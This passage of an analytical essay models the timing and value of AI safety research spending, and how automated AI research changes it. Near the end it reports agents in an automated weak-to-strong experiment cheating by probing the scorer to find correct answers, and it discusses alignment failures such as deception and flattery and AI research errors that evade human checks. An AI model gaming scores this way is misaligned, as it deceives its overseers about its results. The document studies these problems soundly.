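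The loss of relevance makes all work less valuable by the same factor, whenever people do it, so the premium is still e^((q + sg)τ). In five years, someone who believes the deadline has a constant yearly chance of arriving will expect it to be just as far away as they do now, so their work won't be any better aimed. For them, d should include only what people learn as the years pass, such as how AI systems turn out to be built.

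How far away the deadline is matters much more to someone who expects it around a particular date, as Ord did in 2014. He thought most of the risk was at least 25 years away, so the deadline was unlikely to arrive during a short delay. Working early therefore had only a small advantage, which the better foresight gained by waiting could easily outweigh. His advice to leave most specific research for later made sense on that forecast, but it doesn't apply now that he sees a substantial chance of the deadline arriving in the next few years.

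### Diminishing returns within a year

The discussion so far has assumed that a researcher-year contributes the same amount of research however many other people are working at the time. But crowding reduces what each researcher adds, as it does with the trash removal in Kwa's example, so a field that triples its budget for one year won't get three times as much done. These diminishing returns within a year are separate from diminishing returns to cumulative effort, and they favour spreading work across years even when everyone knows the deadline.

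Cook and Corlouer assume that the research produced in a year rises with that year's spending to the power 0.3, so doubling spending produces 1.23 times as much research. Spending $10 million a year for ten years then produces 10 × 10^0.3, or about 20 units of research, while spending the whole $100 million in one year produces 100^0.3, or about 4 (own calculation). Gan's square-root returns to safety computing power are another example of diminishing returns.

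If a field spends more each year, an extra dollar buys more research in an early, uncrowded year than in a late one. Let yearly research be proportional to spending to the power η, and let spending grow at rate g. The extra research that a dollar buys then falls at rate (1 − η)g, while the stock of research grows at rate ηg. With s now measuring the returns to that stock, the yearly loss from delay is (own calculation)

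q + (1 − η)g + sηg − d.

With a known deadline, only the second and fourth terms remain. If η is 0.3 and g is 20%, the second term is 14% a year. Before accounting for foresight, money spent now is therefore worth twice as much as the same amount spent in five years, regardless of the shape of the returns curve.

When the deadline is uncertain, crowding also makes the choice of curve less important. With q at 5% and no foresight, the five-year premiums for s = 0, 0.5, 1 and 2 become 2.6, 3.0, 3.5 and 4.7, a much narrower range than in the table. The logarithmic figure (s = 1) doesn't change. The range narrows because the steepness measured against cumulative spending is 1 − η + ηs, which runs only from 0.7 to 1.3 as s goes from 0 to 2. Historical estimates that compare results with cumulative spending, like those for drug discovery, already include this crowding, so adding it again would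 count it twice.

The value of 0.3 is an estimate, for which Cook gives a 90% range of 0.1 to 0.6. Cook also says that some of the model's parameters got no more than five minutes' thought.

### Cook and Corlouer's spending model

In Cook and Corlouer's model, a single funder controls all the money for reducing risks from AI, and each year invests whatever it doesn't spend on research or influence. If AGI arrives when preparedness (the combination of the two) is S, then

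chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−l(S − S₀))),

where S₀ is the level that gives a 50% chance and l sets how sharply the chance rises around it. Cook and Corlouer searched numerically for the spending schedule with the best overall chance of success, averaged over possible arrival dates.

In the model, difficulty depends on two inputs, the chance of success if AGI arrived immediately and l. An easy problem has a 25% chance and an l of 0.2, a medium one 10% and 0.1, and a hard one 4% and 0.05. To reach even odds, preparedness has to rise by (ln 3)/0.2, or about 5.5 units, for an easy problem and by (ln 24)/0.05, or about 64 units, for a hard one (own calculation). The next table gives the approximate average share of its capital that the funder should spend each year between 2022 and 2030.

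| Difficulty | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

An earlier median deadline always means faster spending. A harder problem means faster spending if the median is 2030, but slower spending if it is 2040 or 2050. No single steepness could describe this effect, because the slope of an S-shaped curve rises before it falls.

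In the model, returns to the funder's starting capital diminish less steeply than logarithmic returns. The probability of success, discounted for other catastrophes, is 9% with a tenth of the assumed $4 billion, 32% with the full amount, and 67% with ten times as much. The first tenfold increase adds 23 points and the second adds 35, whereas logarithmic returns would make the two gains equal. Comparing the gains just below and just above $4 billion gives a steepness of about 0.7 (own calculations).

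Other parts of the model make the spending rates hard to use as advice. Cook and Corlouer think its biggest weakness is how poorly it treats research by people outside the funder's control. This matters here because growth in other people's work makes early deadlines more neglected in the premium formula. They also derived the $4 billion from an estimate of $32.3 billion in total wealth committed to effective altruism. More than half of that estimated wealth belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange collapsed the month after they published.

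The extreme rates also shrink when the inputs are uncertain. Cook later ran a simulation that varied nearly all the inputs and found that the best constant spending rate was 4–6% of capital a year. If the rate could change once, the best plan was to spend about 8% a year until 2030 and 6% after that. The simulation used few samples, but these rates are above the 3% or less that Cook and Corlouer estimated funders were spending.

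In *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, Cook (2022) used the same model to estimate how much a funder gains by correcting a mistaken forecast. A funder who switches from near certainty in a 2039 median to near certainty in a 2027 median, and changes its spending to match, raises its chance of success by a relative 40% or so. The opposite correction raises it by about 20%. Changes of less than ten percentage points in the funder's confidence make little or no difference, so small disagreements about timelines don't matter much for the spending rate.

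### Why an S-shaped curve can favour saving

An S-shaped curve alone can't make a postponed researcher-year more valuable. If work contributes equally whenever people do it, early work counts at every deadline that late work does, and also at deadlines that arrive before the late work is done. At most, the curve can make early work nearly worthless at those earlier deadlines. Waiting then loses very little value, and a modest return on investment is enough to justify it.

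A case with two possible deadlines shows how this works (own calculation). A dollar spent now counts at both. A dollar saved until after the early deadline has passed grows into G dollars' worth of research, but counts only at the late one. Spending now is better if

(probability of early deadline × early marginal return) / (probability of late deadline × late marginal return) > G − 1.

Suppose the deadlines are equally likely, and savings grow by 8.5% a year for ten years after allowing for the rising cost of research. Then G is 2.26, and the early marginal return must be at least 1.26 times the late one to justify spending now. In the earlier example with deadlines at 100 and 400 researcher-years, this ratio was 4 under logarithmic returns and 2.6 under a lognormal belief with σ = 2.3, so the funder should spend now in both cases. With the strongly S-shaped curve of σ = 1, the ratio was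 0.43, so the funder should save. Without investment returns, G would be 1 and spending now would be better in all three cases.

The same mechanism helps explain the low rates for hard problems in Cook and Corlouer's table. On their curve, an extra unit of preparedness raises the chance of success 6.5 times as much at the midpoint as at the 4% starting point (own calculation: 0.5 × 0.5 divided by 0.04 × 0.96). If AGI will probably arrive after 2040, the funder can invest until it has enough money to reach the steep part of the curve. If AGI will probably arrive by 2030, the investments don't have time to grow, so the funder should spend quickly and get as far up the curve as it can.

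Saving for a late deadline while expecting an early one is harder to justify. Cook and Corlouer found that it was only occasionally the best plan. In one such case, the median date for AGI was 2030, but the chance of success was only 0.1% if AGI arrived immediately, and a few decades of work could make success feasible. The funder also had to apply a low discount rate and be able to rely on research without much influence over AI companies. If the funder cannot afford to spend enough to get past the flat left-hand part of the curve, a steadier rate of spending is better.

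Dickens's 2021 model gives a much lower spending rate for short timelines. It uses lognormal distributions for both the research spending needed and the arrival date. The best rate in the first decade is 5% of capital a year if the median arrival date is ten years away, while spending peaks at about 3% a year if the median is 2050.

The difference comes mainly from assumptions other than the returns curve. Dickens assumes that money can turn into research instantly at any scale, so a late burst of spending carries no penalty. The model also assigns value to money left over after AGI arrives. An earlier draft assigned it none, and the best plan then spent a much larger share of capital each decade. We therefore can't infer which returns curve is right from these spending rates, because they also depend on what else the funder wants to do with the money.

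### Work that has to wait for the real system

The strongest reason to postpone safety research may be that some of it isn't possible until the dangerous system exists. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, studies when to launch a superintelligent AI, judged by the interests of people alive today. In the basic model, the chance that a launch causes catastrophe falls by a constant fraction every year:

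chance of catastrophe at t = p₀ × e^(−rt)

This curve shows risk over calendar time, with no separate variable for effort. If cumulative effort E grows at rate g, the equation makes risk proportional to E^(−r/g), and the steepness is 1 + r/g (own calculation). With progress of 10% a year (r = 0.1) and effort growing at 20% (g = 0.2), the steepness is about 1.5. If researchers instead work at a constant pace, risk falls exponentially with effort.

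In a more detailed version, the rate of progress changes over time. Bostrom assumes moderate progress before AGI is possible, since researchers can only study weaker systems and build theories. Once a system is ready, they can examine it directly and use it to help with the research, so progress is very fast for some weeks or months and still fast for about a year. It then slows as they run out of tractable problems. In many of the scenarios, the best plan is to pause for a few months or years before full deployment.

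This looks like a large value of d, concentrated at one moment. But if the developers don't pause, the period when research is most productive is very short, so almost nobody can benefit from it. A researcher who expects no pause therefore has a much weaker reason to wait than one who expects a pause of a year or more. Bostrom's rates of progress are also assumptions about a kind of research that nobody has done yet.

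Gan's paper on risk ceilings directly tests whether to wait until research is more productive. It models an 18-month period in which AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts. The company developing the AI can pause once, for 12 months, and move computing power from capability research to safety research. Without a pause, the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Because the danger builds up throughout the period, what the company learns late cannot reduce the risk it has already taken, much as late work misses early deadlines.

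| Productivity of safety research by the end | Early knowledge that still applies at the end | Best month to start the pause | Chance of catastrophe: pause at once | Chance of catastrophe: pause at the best time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Triples | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| No change | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Triples | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Waiting makes a noticeable difference only if later research is more productive and early knowledge also goes out of date. Even then, it lowers the risk by three percentage points. If early knowledge keeps its value, a threefold rise in productivity doesn't justify any delay, though a much larger rise, of the kind Bostrom has in mind, might justify it.

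Pausing too late can be harmful. If the company keeps devoting its usual 5% of computing power to safety, a short pause after about month 16 raises the chance of catastrophe. By then the existing system is dangerous to keep running, and little development remains for the knowledge gained during the pause to make safer.

Gan's paper on computing power reaches a similar conclusion about moving resources from customers to safety. The ratio of safety computing to customer computing should generally start high and fall over the period. It should rise only if safety research becomes more than 3.2 times as productive by the end. This result depends partly on weighting customer services equally at every date. In growth models where people care less about extra consumption as they get richer, society should instead shift resources towards safety over time.

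## What changes if AI systems do most of the later research

The premium on early work in the previous section rests on the assumption that cumulative effort grows at a steady rate. At 21% a year, a field's cumulative effort takes 12 years to grow tenfold (own calculation: ln 10/ln 1.21). If AI systems learn to do safety research, the same growth could take months. It would probably happen shortly before the deadline, because an AI that can replace researchers is likely to be close to the kind of AI that poses the danger.

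Returns curves are hard to apply to a jump this large. When effort rises tenfold, the value of an extra researcher-year falls by a factor of 10^s, where s is the steepness. If s could be anywhere from 0.8 to 1.2, that factor could be anywhere from about 6 to 16. For a hundredfold rise, the range is about 40 to 250. The jump can also take effort far beyond the levels at which anyone has thought carefully about the problem's difficulty. And because the curve's only input is the amount of effort, its result is the same for 9,000 researcher-years of human work over several decades and for an equivalent amount of AI work in the last six months.

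### A tenfold jump under different curves

Suppose again that a problem's difficulty is log-uniform between 10 and 100,000 researcher-years, and that people will have done 1,000 researcher-years of work by the deadline. AI systems either add nothing or add the equivalent of 9,000 more. The formulas for the log-uniform case give these results (own calculation), where a 1% efficiency gain means that every researcher-year, human or AI, produces 1% more:

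gain from 1% more efficiency = ln(1.01)/9.21 = 0.11 points

| | Human work only | With AI work |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative effort (researcher-years) | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Chance of success | 50% | 75% |
| Value of one more human researcher-year | 0.0109 points | 0.00109 points |
| Value of a 1% efficiency gain | 0.11 points | 0.11 points |

The AI work makes an extra year of human research worth a tenth as much, but an efficiency gain keeps all its value, like the proportional boosts in Cotton-Barratt's growth model. This favours work that makes later AI research more productive, such as building good tests for AI safety methods or stating problems precisely enough for AI systems to work on them. Without AI help, a year of such work has to raise everyone's output by 0.1%, or one researcher-year in 1,000, to match a year of direct research. With AI help, it only has to raise output by 0.01%,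 because the year of direct research is worth a tenth as much.

That comparison between the two kinds of work holds for any returns curve, because a 1% efficiency gain on 10,000 researcher-years adds the equivalent of 100 researcher-years, whatever each year is worth. The curve determines whether AI labour makes each kind of work more or less valuable. If returns are constant, AI labour doesn't change the value of an extra human year, but it makes a 1% efficiency gain worth ten times as much.

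With an S-shaped curve, the result depends on where total research effort would be without AI and how far AI raises it. If human effort alone would stay on the flat bottom and AI raises the total to the steep middle, an extra year of human research may be worth more than it would be without AI, and an efficiency gain is worth many times more. If human effort alone would reach the middle, AI raises the total to the flat top, where neither is worth much.

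The logarithmic model also gives implausible results for larger increases in effort. If AI added 99,000 researcher-years instead of 9,000, total effort would reach the assumed upper limit and success would be certain. The upper limit matters little when comparing two nearby deadlines, but it needs to be justified when the model includes a large AI workforce.

### Preparing for AI help that comes too late

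Nobody knows whether useful AI researchers will arrive before the deadline. Let q be the probability that they do. In the example, the value of a year of direct human research is then

(1 − q) × 0.0109 + q × 0.00109 points.

| Probability of AI help in time (q) | Value of a direct human year | Share of that value from cases without AI help |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0060 points | 91% |
| 80% | 0.0030 points | 71% |
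| 90% | 0.0021 points | 53% |

Even for someone who is 90% confident that AI systems will help with later research in time, most of the value of direct research today comes from the 10% of cases in which they don't (own calculation). This supports one side of the dispute about AI labour, which holds that people doing direct research now should mostly prepare for a future in which AI help comes too late, and leave to AI systems any work those systems could do later.

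MacAskill and Taylor's note for Forethought supports part of this view. In their 2027 scenario, there is little time to use AI labour between the automation of AI research and the arrival of superintelligence. They think developing detailed plans for reducing risk with techniques that are ready now is especially valuable on such a timeline.

AI labour can also raise or lower the advantage of early deadlines over late ones, depending on when it arrives. Suppose people will have done 250 researcher-years by the early deadline and 1,000 by the late one, which gives the early deadline an advantage of 4 under logarithmic returns. If AI adds 9,000 researcher-years before either deadline, the totals are 9,250 and 10,000, and the advantage falls to 1.08. If AI adds them after the early deadline but before the late one, the totals are 250 and 10,000, and the advantage rises to 40. If AI multiplies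 human effort by the same factor before both deadlines, the advantage stays at 4 (own calculation). Someone who favours early deadlines because the field is still small is therefore assuming that the field won't have a large AI workforce before those deadlines.

### How much research AI systems do now

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work. If AI does 26% of the work, rather than the 90% in the example above, and people do as much as before, AI adds 0.26/0.74, or 35%, to what people produce (own calculation).

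The share of research that AI systems do depends on what people count. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged in May. But research also involves deciding what to try next. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a test of this at difficult moments in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026.

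The speedup in research would be a better measure for the returns curve. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the source of the earlier estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the company's scores on a combined index of benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help.

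Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to more complex work. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's CSET, goes further and concludes that existing evidence is insufficient to measure or forecast the automation of AI research.

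These figures also describe research on making AI more capable, and speeding up that research brings the deadline closer. In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (80,000 Hours, 2026), Ord warns that AI may accelerate capability research more than work on alignment or governance, so that the world reaches each level of capability less prepared. Suppose nearly all the safety work still lies ahead, and AI makes capability research m times as fast and safety research k times as fast. The deadline then arrives in 1/m of the time, so the amount of safety work done by then changes by a factor of k/m. If capability research becomes twice as fast and safety research 1.5 times as fast, the field does a quarter less work before the deadline, and its chance of success in the example falls by 3.1 points. If safety research instead becomes three times as fast while capability research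 still doubles in speed, the chance rises by 4.4 points (own calculation).

### Experiments on automated safety research

Two experiments at Anthropic measured how results improve as AI agents put more hours into safety problems. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents work on training a strong model using only a weaker one's judgements. People would face a similar problem in supervising AI smarter than themselves. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and a score of 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers.

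Two of the researchers spent seven days improving existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine Claude agents reached 0.97 in five days, working a total of 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000, or $22 an hour. In a separate comparison, a team of agents that each started with a different research direction improved faster and ended with a higher score than a team of the same size that chose its own directions. The second team soon settled on a few approaches, so an extra agent-hour added less when the agents all had the same ideas.

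The agents' success did not carry over fully to new settings. One of their best methods also worked on mathematics and coding data, but another failed on coding. When Wen and colleagues tried a leading method on a production model, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. Agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. For example, they found correct answers by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score went up.

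The second experiment covered more kinds of problem. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set teams of five agents to work on ten known failures, including deception, flattery and obeying disguised harmful requests. Each agent proposed a training method, tested it in about 30 minutes on a single chip, shared the result and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The researchers plotted the best score so far against the number of methods tried. By the end, the best methods had closed between 26% (flattery) and 96% (exploiting flaws in a task's scoring) of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one.

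Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, covering seven of the failures. The agents outperformed the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. Five agents working 6.4 hours on each of the seven failures makes 224 agent-hours, and 30 ideas at up to eight hours each makes at most 240 human hours. By this crude measure, an agent-hour was worth roughly a human hour (own calculation). The comparison favours the agents because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas. But the agents cost about $4 an hour, excluding computing for experiments, while the researchers cost $150 an hour.

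Neither experiment can establish the shape of the returns curve for safety research. The scores have a ceiling, so measured progress must eventually flatten. Each of the ten searches also used at most 240 agent-hours, too few to show how returns change as effort grows by several factors of ten. The main limit, reflected in the title of one version of the second paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), is that the agents worked on failures that people had already identified and learned to measure.

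The second experiment gives some direct evidence about efficiency gains. When Chen and colleagues removed the survey of earlier research that agents read at the start, the agents closed 20.7% of the gap on flattery, down from 29.4%. On that problem, 98% of the agents' methods followed an approach human researchers had published in 2023. The test used only one run with the survey and one without, but it suggests that published human research makes later AI research more productive. If so, some of today's direct work keeps more of its value than the tenfold fall in the example implies.

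### Whether human and AI effort add up

The example simply added 9,000 researcher-years of AI work to 1,000 of human work. The other side of the dispute rejects this step. If people and AI systems do different parts of the job and each part makes the other more useful, it may be better to multiply them. For example, let H be human effort, A be AI effort, and

E = √(H × A).

With 1,000 and 9,000 researcher-years, E is 3,000, and the chance of success is 62% instead of 75%. Under logarithmic returns, the value of an extra human year is now

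1/(2 × 9.21 × H) = 0.0054 points,

which doesn't depend on A at all. Human work is worth half as much as it was without AI, compared with a tenth when the two kinds of effort add up, and further growth in AI labour doesn't reduce its value (own calculation). The square root is only an illustration, but it shows that the advice to leave research to later AI systems depends as much on the way effort combines as on the returns curve.

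Research also depends on computing power and time for experiments, not just labour. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that people would have to work about five times as fast to double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic's own estimate implies a figure nearer 40, which the Redwood piece considers much too high. If cumulative safety research responded to labour in the same way, ten times the labour would multiply it by 2.7 using the figure of five, or by 1.5 using 40. The chance of success in the example would then be 61% or 55%, respectively (own calculation).

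As Ord pointed out in 2014, some work has to happen in a fixed order. Suppose a solution needs twelve month-long experiments, each depending on the result of the one before. If AI researchers arrive six months before the deadline, no number of them can finish unless people have already done the first six experiments. Chen and colleagues expect this to be a growing problem, because the more serious failures may appear only when AI systems work for days at a time, and researchers may need many long runs to study them. They think alignment could therefore improve more slowly than capability. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord says that more copies of an AI also can't speed up experience that depends on events that haven't happened yet.

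A more basic objection is that people may not be able to tell whether AI safety research is right. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy ones, where even experts may disagree about what counts as a good answer. AI's successes in mathematics came on crisp tasks. Safety researchers can't release a dangerous system to see whether it misbehaves, so they must study weaker systems or artificial tests and then judge what the results mean. This is a fuzzy task, and people often get such judgements wrong.

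Human researchers make these mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why errors in research done by AI may be harder to catch. Training rewards AI systems for work that people approve of, so the errors that remain tend to be ones that people miss. AI systems also make mistakes a person wouldn't think to look for. For instance, an AI might choose a file name that reveals to the model under study that it is being tested. In most sciences, later experiments expose earlier mistakes, but a mistaken judgement that an AI is safe could lead to a catastrophe before anyone corrects it.

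AI researchers that share the same training may also make the same mistakes. The effect can be large. Averaging N estimates whose errors have a correlation of ρ is as informative as averaging

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. With ρ = 0.1, a hundred AI assessments of a system's safety are worth 9.2 independent ones, and a thousand are worth 9.9 (own calculation). The other 900 add almost nothing. A team that assumed they were independent would be far too confident.

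The threshold model cannot represent this kind of error, because extra effort never does harm in that model. Suppose people have a 50% chance of finding a real solution without AI help, and a 75% chance of believing they have found one with it. If more than a third of those supposed solutions are wrong, the true chance of success falls below 50%, and the AI work has made things worse (own calculation). Wrongly believing they have succeeded also leaves people with no reason to try to delay, as they might if they knew they had failed.

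This makes research on checking AI work unusually valuable. Let q now be the chance that AI researchers arrive in time and people can rely on their results. Otherwise, assume that people notice the problem and fall back on their own work. The chance of success is then 50% + 25% × q, so raising q by one percentage point adds 0.25 percentage points. At q = 50%, that gain equals the gain from 42 years of direct human research (own calculation: 0.25/0.0060). Nobody knows how many years of work it would take to raise q by one percentage point.

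Bowkis and colleagues see two main approaches. Researchers could train AI systems on tasks people can check and test whether good behaviour carries over to tasks they can't, or they could break hard judgements into parts people can check. Both approaches have unsolved problems, which people can't safely leave to AI researchers whose work they don't yet know how to judge. On this argument, people should work on these problems before the jump in AI labour, even if the returns curve suggests that most other human research is dispensable.
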